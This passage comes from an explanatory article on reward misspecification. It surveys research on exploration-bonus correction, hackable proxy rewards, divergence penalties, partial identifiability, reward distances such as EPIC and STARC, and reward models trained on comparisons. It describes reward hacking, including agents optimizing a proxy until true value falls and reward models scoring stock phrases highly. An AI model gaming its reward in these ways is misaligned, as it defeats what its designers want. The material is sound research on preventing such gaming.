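| Repaid after 10 steps (GRM), normalized | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step (GRM), normalized | 36.9 | 37.5 |

In the second setting, the agent learned the task only when given the ordinary bonus, but it took longer than necessary to complete it. Subtracting the bonus 1 or 10 steps after it was given removed most of the delay. PBIM removed much less of it, although in theory its optimal policy is the same.

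Each figure seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so luck may explain some of the differences. For example, the unnormalized version with D = 1 learned the task at α = 0.025 but not at α = 0.02. Forbes and colleagues attribute its better results at higher α to the stronger signal.

In a second test, an agent walked along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Forbes and colleagues deliberately made the RND bonus large and unhelpful. Without a bonus, the agent found the shortest path in about 500 episodes. With ordinary RND, it took around 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Over ten runs, only the agents with no bonus and those with D = 1 reached the shortest path every time.

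An agent that correctly predicts the later subtraction of the bonus has no reason to pursue it. Forbes and colleagues therefore regard a long delay before the subtraction as an advantage, because the agent takes longer to learn that the bonus has no net effect. The bonus guides exploration only while the agent's value estimates are wrong, and an agent that learns about the subtraction before it finds the goal stops exploring too soon. Forbes and colleagues suggest that this is why PBIM took longer than the ordinary bonus to converge in the easier grid setting, 1.67 million steps against 1.46 million.

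### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

PBIM failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge. An episode there can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of more than 10^19 in the last. In one run of each version, the agent almost immediately stopped moving and never scored a point. GRM worked best with D = 1 but still earned significantly less than ordinary RND.

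Forbes, Wang and colleagues adapted PIES to shrink the RND bonus itself, so that it reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. In this game, the agent apparently still needed the bonus.

Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), relies on the fact that a bonus can favor some actions over others without changing which one is best. For example, doubling the true reward adds a bonus that depends on the agent's actions but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. ADOPS therefore changes a bonus only when it would change which action is best.

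The agent keeps separate estimates of future true reward and future bonuses. For each action, the method compares two totals:

- the value of the current policy, in true reward plus bonuses
- the value of taking this action and then following the current policy, in true reward plus bonuses

If the action is worse than the policy in true reward but at least as good in total, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action's total is slightly below the policy's. If the action is at least as good in true reward but worse in total, ADOPS raises the bonus until the totals match. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

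For example, suppose the current policy is worth 10 in true reward and 2 in bonuses, for a total of 12. An action is worth 8 in true reward, has an immediate bonus of 3 and leads to future bonuses worth 2, for a total of 13. ADOPS lowers the immediate bonus from 3 to just under 2, and the total falls to just under 12. If the immediate bonus had been 1, the total would have been 11 and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

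This method doesn't need episodes that end, and it places no condition on the original bonus. Its proof instead assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. The first assumption is hard to meet, because designers use exploration bonuses mainly where the agent has seen little true reward to estimate from. Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are much better later in training, and tested a variant called ADOPES that phases the correction in gradually.

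Forbes and colleagues ran each version of GRM 10 times, and PIES, ordinary RND and each ADOPS variant 20 times. All the ADOPS variants ended with higher average scores than GRM and PIES, but only ADOPES was significantly better than ordinary RND, with a p-value of 0.038. This is modest evidence, because a standard correction for testing three variants would require a p-value below about 0.017. The variant with half the usual bonus also learned fastest, which suggests that the usual weight was too high. Their comparison doesn't include ordinary RND with half the bonus, so lowering α alone might produce part of the improvement.

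### Bonuses that disappear by themselves

Some bonuses need no correction because they fade with experience. If a visit counter runs throughout training and α is 1, a state earns a bonus of 0.01 on its hundredth visit and 0.0001 on its ten-thousandth. A fixed difference in true reward between two policies will eventually outweigh these bonuses. In the key-and-door experiment, the counter reset every episode, so the incentive to dawdle never faded.

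The RND bonus also fades as the imitator network learns to match its target. In the cliff experiment, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had to slow the imitator's learning, because otherwise the bonus might have dropped to almost zero and preserved the optimal policy without any repair. Their result therefore shows what a persistent bonus can do. A designer with a small environment and a normal learning rate might never see the problem.

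But the bonus doesn't always fade. Prediction error stays high at a noisy screen, and a visit count stays low if every random image counts as a new state. A bonus can also fade before the agent has found the goal. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed adjusting the bonus's weight automatically, raising it when the agent needs to explore and lowering it otherwise, but their method doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares twelve families of adaptive rewards and describes the relation between a reward's rate of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

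### Whether a useful bonus is an error

Singh, Lewis and Barto questioned the assumption that an agent should be trained on the reward that its designer cares about. They treated the choice of training reward as an optimization problem in its own right, now called the optimal reward problem:

best training reward = the R that maximizes the expected true return of this agent when it learns from R

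An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan can do no better than to optimize the true reward. A limited agent sometimes can.

Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, with food ten steps away. It looks only one step ahead, and it returns to the start after each meal. The true reward counts only meals, so the agent has no reason to prefer forward over back until it is next to the food, and it wanders at random. A trip takes 82 steps on average, so it gets about 12 meals in 1,000 steps. If the designer adds a small bonus for entering squares the agent hasn't visited since its last meal, it walks straight to the food and gets 100 meals. An agent that could plan ten steps ahead would get 100 meals without the bonus.

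The key-and-door results also show that the same kind of bonus can help one learner and slightly hinder another. In the harder setting, the agent trained with the ordinary bonus reached the goal in 62 steps, while the agent trained on the true reward never learned to reach it. In the easier setting, the bonus added about 1.4 steps.

An exploration bonus is wrong as a description of what the designer wants, because it adds a superfluous feature. But a designer who adds it to help the agent learn isn't claiming that novelty matters for its own sake. Booth and colleagues' advice to keep one reward that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn applies here. The task reward should match the goal, and the learning reward should produce an agent that scores well on the task reward.

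By this standard, a prediction-error bonus that keeps an agent at a noisy screen is an error, but the corridor bonus isn't. Whether a bonus is an error can also depend on the agent. Suppose the corridor has a side passage with hundreds of empty squares, and the bonuses there add up to more than a meal is worth. The short-sighted agent might walk past it, while an agent that plans far ahead would explore every square before eating. A designer who upgrades the agent therefore has to check the bonus again, even if the bonus and the goal stay the same.

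## When a wrong proxy is still safe to optimize

Whether a wrong proxy is safe to optimize depends on how it differs from the true reward and on which policies the agent can choose from. For example, an exploration bonus that is useful for a weaker agent can be harmful for a stronger one, because the stronger agent can reach policies that the weaker one can't. Skalse and colleagues built their definitions around these two factors.

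### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable if they rank some pair of available policies in strictly opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a training step that raises the proxy value never lowers the true value, whichever policies training passes through. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict condition because nobody can reliably predict which policies those will be.

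Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in a set in the same order, including ties. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. A trivial proxy is unhackable with any true reward, but the agent learns nothing from it, so an unhackable proxy isn't necessarily useful.

A simplification is an unhackable proxy that keeps every tie in the true reward, reverses none of its strict rankings, and turns at least one of those rankings into a tie.

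### The cleaning robot

The household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms has eight plans. The numbers in brackets below are the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

As the discussion of missing features showed, true values of (1, 1, 1) are unhackable with the proxy (1, 1, 0) but hackable with (1, 0, 0). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is safe because a plan with a higher proxy value cleans at least one more counted room, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. However, this proxy isn't a simplification, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen are worth the same to the owner, but the proxy gives them 1 and 0.

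Suppose the proxy is (1, 1, 1), so it counts clean rooms, but the owner values the rooms differently. If the true values are (1, 1.5, 2), the best single room is worth 2, two rooms are worth between 2.5 and 3.5, and the whole house is worth 4.5. Any set of clean rooms is worth more than any set with fewer rooms, so the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, and the proxy is a simplification. If the true values are (1, 1.5, 3), the kitchen alone is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth 2.5, but the proxy ranks the two rooms higher. The proxy and the true reward become hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

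A designer can't choose freely which distinctions to erase. Suppose the owner doesn't mind a dirty attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. A reward that adds up a value for each room can express this only by giving the attic a weight of 0, but then the attic also doesn't matter when the other rooms are dirty.

### Why random policies rule out most safe proxies

These results assume that the robot does not randomize between plans. If it can, the proxy (1, 1, 0) becomes hackable with respect to the true reward (1, 1, 1). Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise doing nothing has an expected value of 0.5 under both. The two reward functions therefore rank these policies in opposite order.

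Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this example. It applies to any finite environment where every state is reachable, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set. The set of all policies, including stochastic ones, meets this condition. Any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set of policies are equivalent on it.

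A mixing argument shows why. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable and neither is trivial, then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. An agent can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, and following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Under either reward function, the value of this mixture is a fraction λ of the way from the lowest value to the highest.

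Suppose some other policy is 40% of the way up under R₁ and 60% under R₂. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is better than this policy under R₁ and worse under R₂, so the pair is hackable after all. Every policy must therefore be the same fraction of the way up under both functions, which means the two functions rank all policies identically.

The mixture isn't an ordinary policy, because the agent has to remember the coin toss and an ordinary policy looks only at the current state. In a hallway, an agent that tosses once walks in one direction to the end, while an agent that tosses at every step wanders back and forth. But some ordinary policy always has the same visit counts as the mixture, as in the lawn robot example, and therefore the same value, since value depends only on visit counts. The argument therefore covers the set of all ordinary policies.

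A smaller set may not contain these mixtures, so Skalse and colleagues use a local version of the argument. In an open set, visit counts can shift slightly in every possible direction. If the two reward functions' surfaces of equal value cross at some policy, a small step into the region between them raises one value and lowers the other. If the proxy is safe to optimize, the surfaces must therefore coincide there, and because value is linear in the visit counts, they coincide everywhere.

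The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies whose proxy value is within some small ε of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain an open set.

Rounding off fine distinctions fails too. Suppose an agent can stay in any of three places with true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and the proxy rounds these to 1, 1 and 0. Tossing a coin to choose between the best and worst places gives an expected true reward of 5 and an expected proxy reward of 0.5. Staying in the middle place gives a higher proxy reward, 1, but a lower true reward, 4.

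Theorem 1 is often shortened to the claim that one of the two reward functions must be constant, and the abstract of Skalse and colleagues' own paper puts it this way. The short version is wrong in two respects:

- The pair can be equivalent with neither member constant. A proxy that doubles the true reward is an example.
- A trivial reward function doesn't have to be constant. A potential-based shaping reward on its own pays different amounts at different steps, but gives every policy the same total if the usual conditions hold.

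*Correlated Proxies* summarizes the theorem differently, saying that an unhackable proxy must equal the true reward up to scaling. This summary leaves out trivial proxies and proxies that differ from the true reward by potential-based shaping, which are also unhackable.

On the set of all policies, almost any error makes a pair of proxy and true rewards hackable. A smoothness weight of 0.99 instead of 1 is enough if the agent can vary speed and smoothness independently. Under the definition, this error is no different from a weight of 0.1.

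### Finite sets of policies

Safe proxies are easier to find when the agent has only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if at least two of these policies have different visit counts, then for every reward function R₁ there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it.

When R₁ isn't trivial, we can find one by gradually changing R₁ into −R₁ along a path that avoids trivial reward functions. By the end of the path, every strict ranking has reversed. R₂ is the reward function at the point where a strict ranking first becomes a tie, when no ranking has reversed yet.

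For example, the driving policies A, B and C from the discussion of wrong weights have true values of 12, 14 and 11. As the smoothness weight falls from 1, B scores higher than A until the weight reaches 0.5, where A and B tie at 11 and C scores 7. The proxy with a weight of 0.5 is therefore unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. It is still imperfect, because the agent may choose A and lose 2 points of true value.

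Theorem 2 guarantees that some such proxy exists, but not that the one a designer has in mind will qualify. A simplification always exists if the policies in the finite set all have different true values, but may not exist if some of them tie. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Any reward function that gives three of these policies the same value gives the fourth that value too, so a designer can't simplify the reward that far without making it trivial.

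### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and say their definition is arguably too strict. One reason is that it treats behaviour with low proxy value and high true value the same as the reverse. A complex behaviour of the first kind makes the proxy and true reward a hackable pair, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. In their example, an agent won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A simple behaviour of this kind is more worrying because the agent may learn it early, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and later abandon it for something that scores higher on the proxy.

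The driving example shows that a hackable pair can be harmless. With a smoothness weight of 0.6, the proxy ranks A, B and C correctly. If the agent can randomize, an equal mixture of B and C has a higher true value than A (12.5 versus 12) but a lower proxy value (9.7 versus 11.2), so the pair is hackable. But B is still the best policy under both functions, so until the agent finds D, fully optimizing the proxy leads it to do what the designer wants.

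The cleaning robot is a similar case. Its three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but each counts as 1 under the proxy. This pair of rewards is hackable, but the robot maximizes both by cleaning the whole house. If it only has time to clean either the kitchen, worth 3, or the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, it picks the other two and loses 0.5 of true reward.

Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements between the proxy and the true reward that are below some size, or weighting each disagreement by how likely it is to come up in training. Other researchers have since proposed ways to measure how far a proxy is from the true reward.

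### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues picture a reward function as an arrow in the space of visit counts that points in the direction where value rises fastest. The angle between two arrows is zero exactly when their reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Constants and potential-based shaping don't change an arrow's direction, so they don't affect the angle.

The cleaning robot chooses once among eight plans, so the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two rewards across those plans.

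| True values | Proxy | Angle | Hackable on the eight plans? | Worst true value after full optimization | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | 15° | No | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | 25° | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 35° | No | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 55° | Yes | 1 | 3 |

The angle and hackability disagree in the middle two rows because a single reversed ranking makes a pair hackable, while the angle reflects how much the two rewards differ overall. In this example, the angle predicts the final loss better than hackability does.

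The angle also helps to explain why the true value can rise and then fall during training. In a simple example, the visit counts of all policies form a region on a flat map. The proxy value rises by 1 per unit east. The true value rises by 1 per unit east and by 2 per unit north, so the angle between them is about 63°. The agent starts inside the region and heads east for 4 units, which raises the true value by 4, until it hits a border that runs from north-west to south-east. To keep raising the proxy value, it follows the border 3 units east and 3 units south to a corner, which lowers the true value by 3.

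| Point on the path | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 4 | 4 |
| Corner | 7 | 1 |

As long as the angle is below 90°, the first stretch always raises the true value. Each later border forces the agent to turn, and any turn can send it in a direction that lowers the true value. A smaller angle makes this less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle, and training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. On the map, the proxy gain along the border is 3 over a distance of 4.24, or 0.71 per unit. With θ = 63° the threshold is 0.89, so the agent stops at the border and keeps a true value of 4. With θ = 30° the threshold is 0.5, so the agent continues, because no reward function within 30° of the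 proxy falls along that border.

The rule can stop optimization too soon. If the true value rose by only 0.5 per unit north, the corner would be worth 5.5, but a designer who knew only that the angle was below 63° would still stop at the border, where the true value is 4.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small environments where 19.3% of their experiments had shown a rise and fall. It prevented the fall every time, but the average loss of reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller at small angles. If the real angle exceeds θ, the rule may provide no protection. The rule therefore suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than getting the best result.

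### Correlation under a base policy

The angle depends on every direction of behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen. *Correlated Proxies* requires only a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable in a new sense if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true value than the base policy.

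This definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also doesn't count a mediocre result as reward hacking if it improves on what the designer had before. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy picks one of the eight plans at random. If the true values are (1, 1, 1), the base policy is worth 1.5. Optimizing the proxy (1, 1, 0) yields a true value of at least 2, so that proxy is safe by this definition, while optimizing (1, 0, 0) may yield only 1, so that proxy is hackable. With true values (1, 1.5, 3), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition but not by this one.

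The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* gives a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair has moved from the base policy's. It equals the ratio of the new policy's share to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

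The two policies below both maximize the proxy (1, 1, 0), for which r is about 0.82.

| Policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean attic and bedroom, never the kitchen | 7 | 1 | −0.12 | 0.5 |
| Clean attic and bedroom, toss a coin for the kitchen | 3 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |

The base policy cleans the kitchen half the time. The proxy ignores the kitchen, so changing that rate would not affect the proxy reward. Training on the proxy minus a penalty for divergence from the base policy therefore favors continuing to clean the kitchen half the time.

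Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, usually the KL divergence, but it normally compares action probabilities rather than visit counts. In a long task, a 1% chance of a wrong turn at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but it gives a 63% chance of taking that turn at least once in 100 steps. The KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. If an action becomes 1,000 times as likely, its log ratio is about 7, while χ² uses the full ratio of 1,000.

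The researchers trained policies in five environments with each kind of penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using χ² divergence and the best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
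| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty | Not tested |

The glucose result is the strongest evidence for penalizing visit counts, because penalizing action probabilities gave no improvement over the base policy. In tomato watering, a small grid world, the penalized policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, so the last column isn't a strict upper limit.

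The two penalties are the same for the chatbot because it answers one prompt at a time. The comparison with KL divergence is also close, at 16.94 against 16.81. The chatbot's "true" reward is only a larger reward model, and the researchers didn't train on it because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

An agent can make things slightly worse or much worse than before, so *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a scale to measure how much worse. The upper point is the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower point is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the paper's grid example these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of the difference between them. The scale is harder to use than to define, because a designer would have to estimate both values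 without a formula for the true reward.

### Training against a whole set of rewards

The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* comes from a lower limit that isn't always tight. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on robust optimization with correlated proxies, calculate exactly how bad the worst reward function with correlation r can be, and train the policy against it. If g is the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy, the guarantee becomes

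true gain / σ_true ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² accounts for the divergence needed to improve the proxy at all. This raises the guaranteed gain from 0.44 to 0.5 for the robot that tosses a coin for the kitchen.

Neither guarantee covers states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained by the earlier method still visited such states and actions. The method uses a neural network to estimate how much the visit counts have changed, and the network had received too little training. Training it longer reduced these visits.

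In the main comparison, the new method achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier one, with similar true rewards. Some of that advantage is expected, because the new method optimizes worst-case return. A fairer test in the traffic and COVID simulators used 1,000 random sets of weights on the true reward's features at each of several correlation levels. Over a wide range of correlations, the new method had a higher average return and less variation.

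The variant that assumes a known list of features did best when the list was right. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from the proxy. A method that protects against wrong weights therefore doesn't necessarily protect against missing features.

Both methods need a value for r, which a designer without the true reward can't measure directly. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

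### Safe and unsafe cases of each error type

None of these measures takes the type of error as an input. Each type includes proxies that are safe for a given set of policies and others that aren't.

| Error | Safe case | Unsafe case |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Proxy (1, 1, 1) when the rooms are worth (1, 1.5, 2) | The same proxy when the kitchen is worth 3 and time is short |
| Missing feature | Proxy ignores the kitchen | Proxy ignores the kitchen and the bedroom |
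| Scope error | Each hour saved on the highway adds half an hour on local streets | Each hour saved adds an hour and a half |
| Shaping reward | Potential-based reward | Bonus of 3 for each step forward and no penalty for stepping back |

The first two safe cases assume that the robot picks one of its eight plans with certainty. The third depends on how traffic responds, which isn't part of either reward function. Only potential-based shaping is safe because of its form alone, provided the conditions on discounting and final states hold. For the other errors, a designer needs to know how large the error is and what the agent can do, as well as the type of error.

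## What reward data cannot tell apart

A designer who can't judge how large a proxy's errors are may instead try to learn the reward from data, such as demonstrations of good behaviour or people's judgments of which of two behaviours is better. But several reward functions may fit the data equally well, however much the designer collects. This is called partial identifiability.

Suppose a robot can go to one of three places, A, B or C, whose true rewards are 10, 4 and 0. An expert demonstrates the task and always goes to A. Rewards of 10, 0 and 4 would produce the same demonstrations, so more demonstrations wouldn't show which rewards are correct. The difference doesn't matter while the robot can reach A. But if someone closes A, a robot that learned the wrong rewards goes to C, the worst place. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues use a case like this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*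 (2020) to argue that an agent can behave perfectly in one environment and still have the wrong reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If R is the true reward, a learner with unlimited data ends up with some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). What the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, is another function, g. The ambiguity is harmless if

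f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R)

In the example, f gives the expert's destination. The condition holds if g is the best destination while A is open, and fails if g is the best destination after A closes.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe the ambiguity by listing the changes to a reward function that don't change the data. Four of them come up repeatedly:

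- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds a difference of potentials, which doesn't change how policies rank.
- Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 can become 10 and −8.
- Changes on impossible transitions affect only the rewards for steps that can't happen in the environment.

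| Data source | What stays open with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Policy of an expert who takes all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including all four above |
| Policy of an expert who makes worse mistakes less often, by a known formula | Potential shaping, redistribution, impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, unreachable transitions |
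| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | Positive scaling, impossible transitions and, in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

Raters who make mistakes can provide more information than raters who don't. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. Raters who never err reveal only the order of these values. If raters err according to the usual logistic formula, they prefer the second outcome to the first 73% of the time and the third to the second 88% of the time, and one can calculate the gaps of 1 and 2 from these rates.

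The gaps between the outcomes' rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. A coin toss between the outcomes worth 0 and 3 is better than a certain 1, but if the best outcome were worth only 1.5, the certain 1 would be better. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which choice is better. In a fixed environment, demonstrations and noisy comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy, but error-free comparisons of parts of runs may not be.

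Noisy comparisons of parts of runs leave so little ambiguity about the reward because the theory includes comparisons between a single step and no step at all. If people instead compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so the constant can't be detected from the data. It can still do harm. If each step on the way to a goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes that reward +1, and the agent may prefer never to reach the goal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset to compensate for this ambiguity, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

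All these results assume that people choose as the model describes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard models are wrong about how people discount the future and respond to risk, among other things. Learning people's biases together with their rewards creates more ambiguity, because someone who always picks tea may like tea and choose well, or dislike tea and choose as badly as possible.

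### When the transition rules change

Suppose a delivery cart can take an icy shortcut or a safe detour worth 0.5. The shortcut ends in a ditch 10% of the time in training and 50% of the time in colder weather.

| | Reward for arriving | Reward for the ditch | Average in training | Average in colder weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

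In training, the averages match, so both rewards favor the shortcut and lead to the same demonstrations. In colder weather, the true reward favors the detour, but the learned reward favors the shortcut even more.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that this can be as bad as one likes. For actions whose transition probabilities change, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and has any averages one cares to name in the new environment. To give the short cut an average of 100 in colder weather, solve

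0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 100

which gives −23.75 for arriving and 223.75 for the ditch. A solution always exists because the two sets of probabilities differ.

The theorem covers every data source that cannot rule out redistribution, including demonstrations. It doesn't cover comparisons of actual runs, because a rater who sees one cart arrive and another land in a ditch can say which is better. It also doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The theorem describes which reward functions fit the data, not which one a learner would pick, and a learner that favors ordinary-looking rewards might never pick one with a bonus for landing in a ditch.

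Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If demonstrations on cold days also showed that the short cut averages −3, only rewards of 2 and −8 would fit.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Comparing two reward functions step by step would count harmless shaping as error. To avoid this, Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same for all versions that differ only by potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of transitions:

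EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores positive scaling, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. If an agent optimizes the wrong reward perfectly, its loss of true value is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is large if the chosen distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies often make. The bound also holds in new environments if K is large enough for them.

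This limit can be very loose, however. With γ = 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ equal to 1, it is 1,600 times the distance. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the limit rules nothing out once the distance reaches 0.125, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97.

EPIC's standard form also uses rewards for transitions that are impossible in the training environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on these transitions. Gleave and colleagues include them deliberately because they may become possible later. A large EPIC distance can therefore be a false alarm in one environment but a useful warning of a scope error in another.

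Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also cancel redistribution over next states. One of their standard forms is

average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the value, under R, of following some fixed policy from state s. Taking the average removes redistribution. Adding potential shaping to R lowers V(s) by the potential Φ(s), so the shaping terms cancel. Dividing the result by its size removes scaling.

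The STARC distance between a proxy reward and the true reward is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. If an agent switches policies without lowering the proxy value, the loss of true value is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst true values. For some such switch, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. EPIC has no such lower bound, so a large EPIC distance doesn't prove that any harm is possible.

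A drawback of STARC is that it depends on the transition rules. The STARC distance between the cart's two rewards is zero in training but positive in colder weather, so a designer has to calculate it using the rules of the environment where the agent will work.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates were less accurate in a larger environment, a simulated robot arm. The distance between the true reward and a copy with potential shaping should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for the true reward and its negative was 1.71, so the estimates still put the rewards in a sensible order.

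Both distances require the true reward. When it isn't available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, on the grounds that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. I find this unconvincing when the methods use the same data. Ten reward models trained on the judgments of raters who favor long answers would probably form a tight cluster.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

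Developers usually assume that people's choices between two answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two answers' scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt therefore changes none of the predicted preferences. If a poem written for one prompt scores 5 and a proof written for another scores 3, that doesn't mean the poem is better.

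*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines the case where no set of scores fits people's preferences. Training then finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the answers equal scores. If nobody compares A with C, the model predicts that people prefer A to C 84% of the time, although most would choose C.

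They also show that the model fits if the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources, such as a "good" and a "bad" generator chosen by the developer. The score is then the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the good source is to produce the answer than the bad source. This makes the data easy to fit, but the score rewards anything that distinguishes the good source's answers from the bad one's. If a stock phrase appears in 20% of the good source's answers and 5% of the bad one's, independently of everything else, it adds about 1.6 points even if it doesn't improve the answer.

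According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), comparison rates alone can't separate rewards from raters' attention and default leanings. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two answers 60% of the time. That answer's reward may be 0.41 points higher. It may also be 0.82 points higher if raters are half as attentive, or no higher if they lean towards confidence by default. Using a larger network or collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

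*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) estimates an answer's average quality and the spread around it. Doubling every average and spread leaves the preferences unchanged, so comparisons can't determine either. The proposed solution is to measure how often each answer exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. If an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and 1 in 50%, its average is 1 and its spread is about 1. This method works only for the kinds of prompts and answers in the data.

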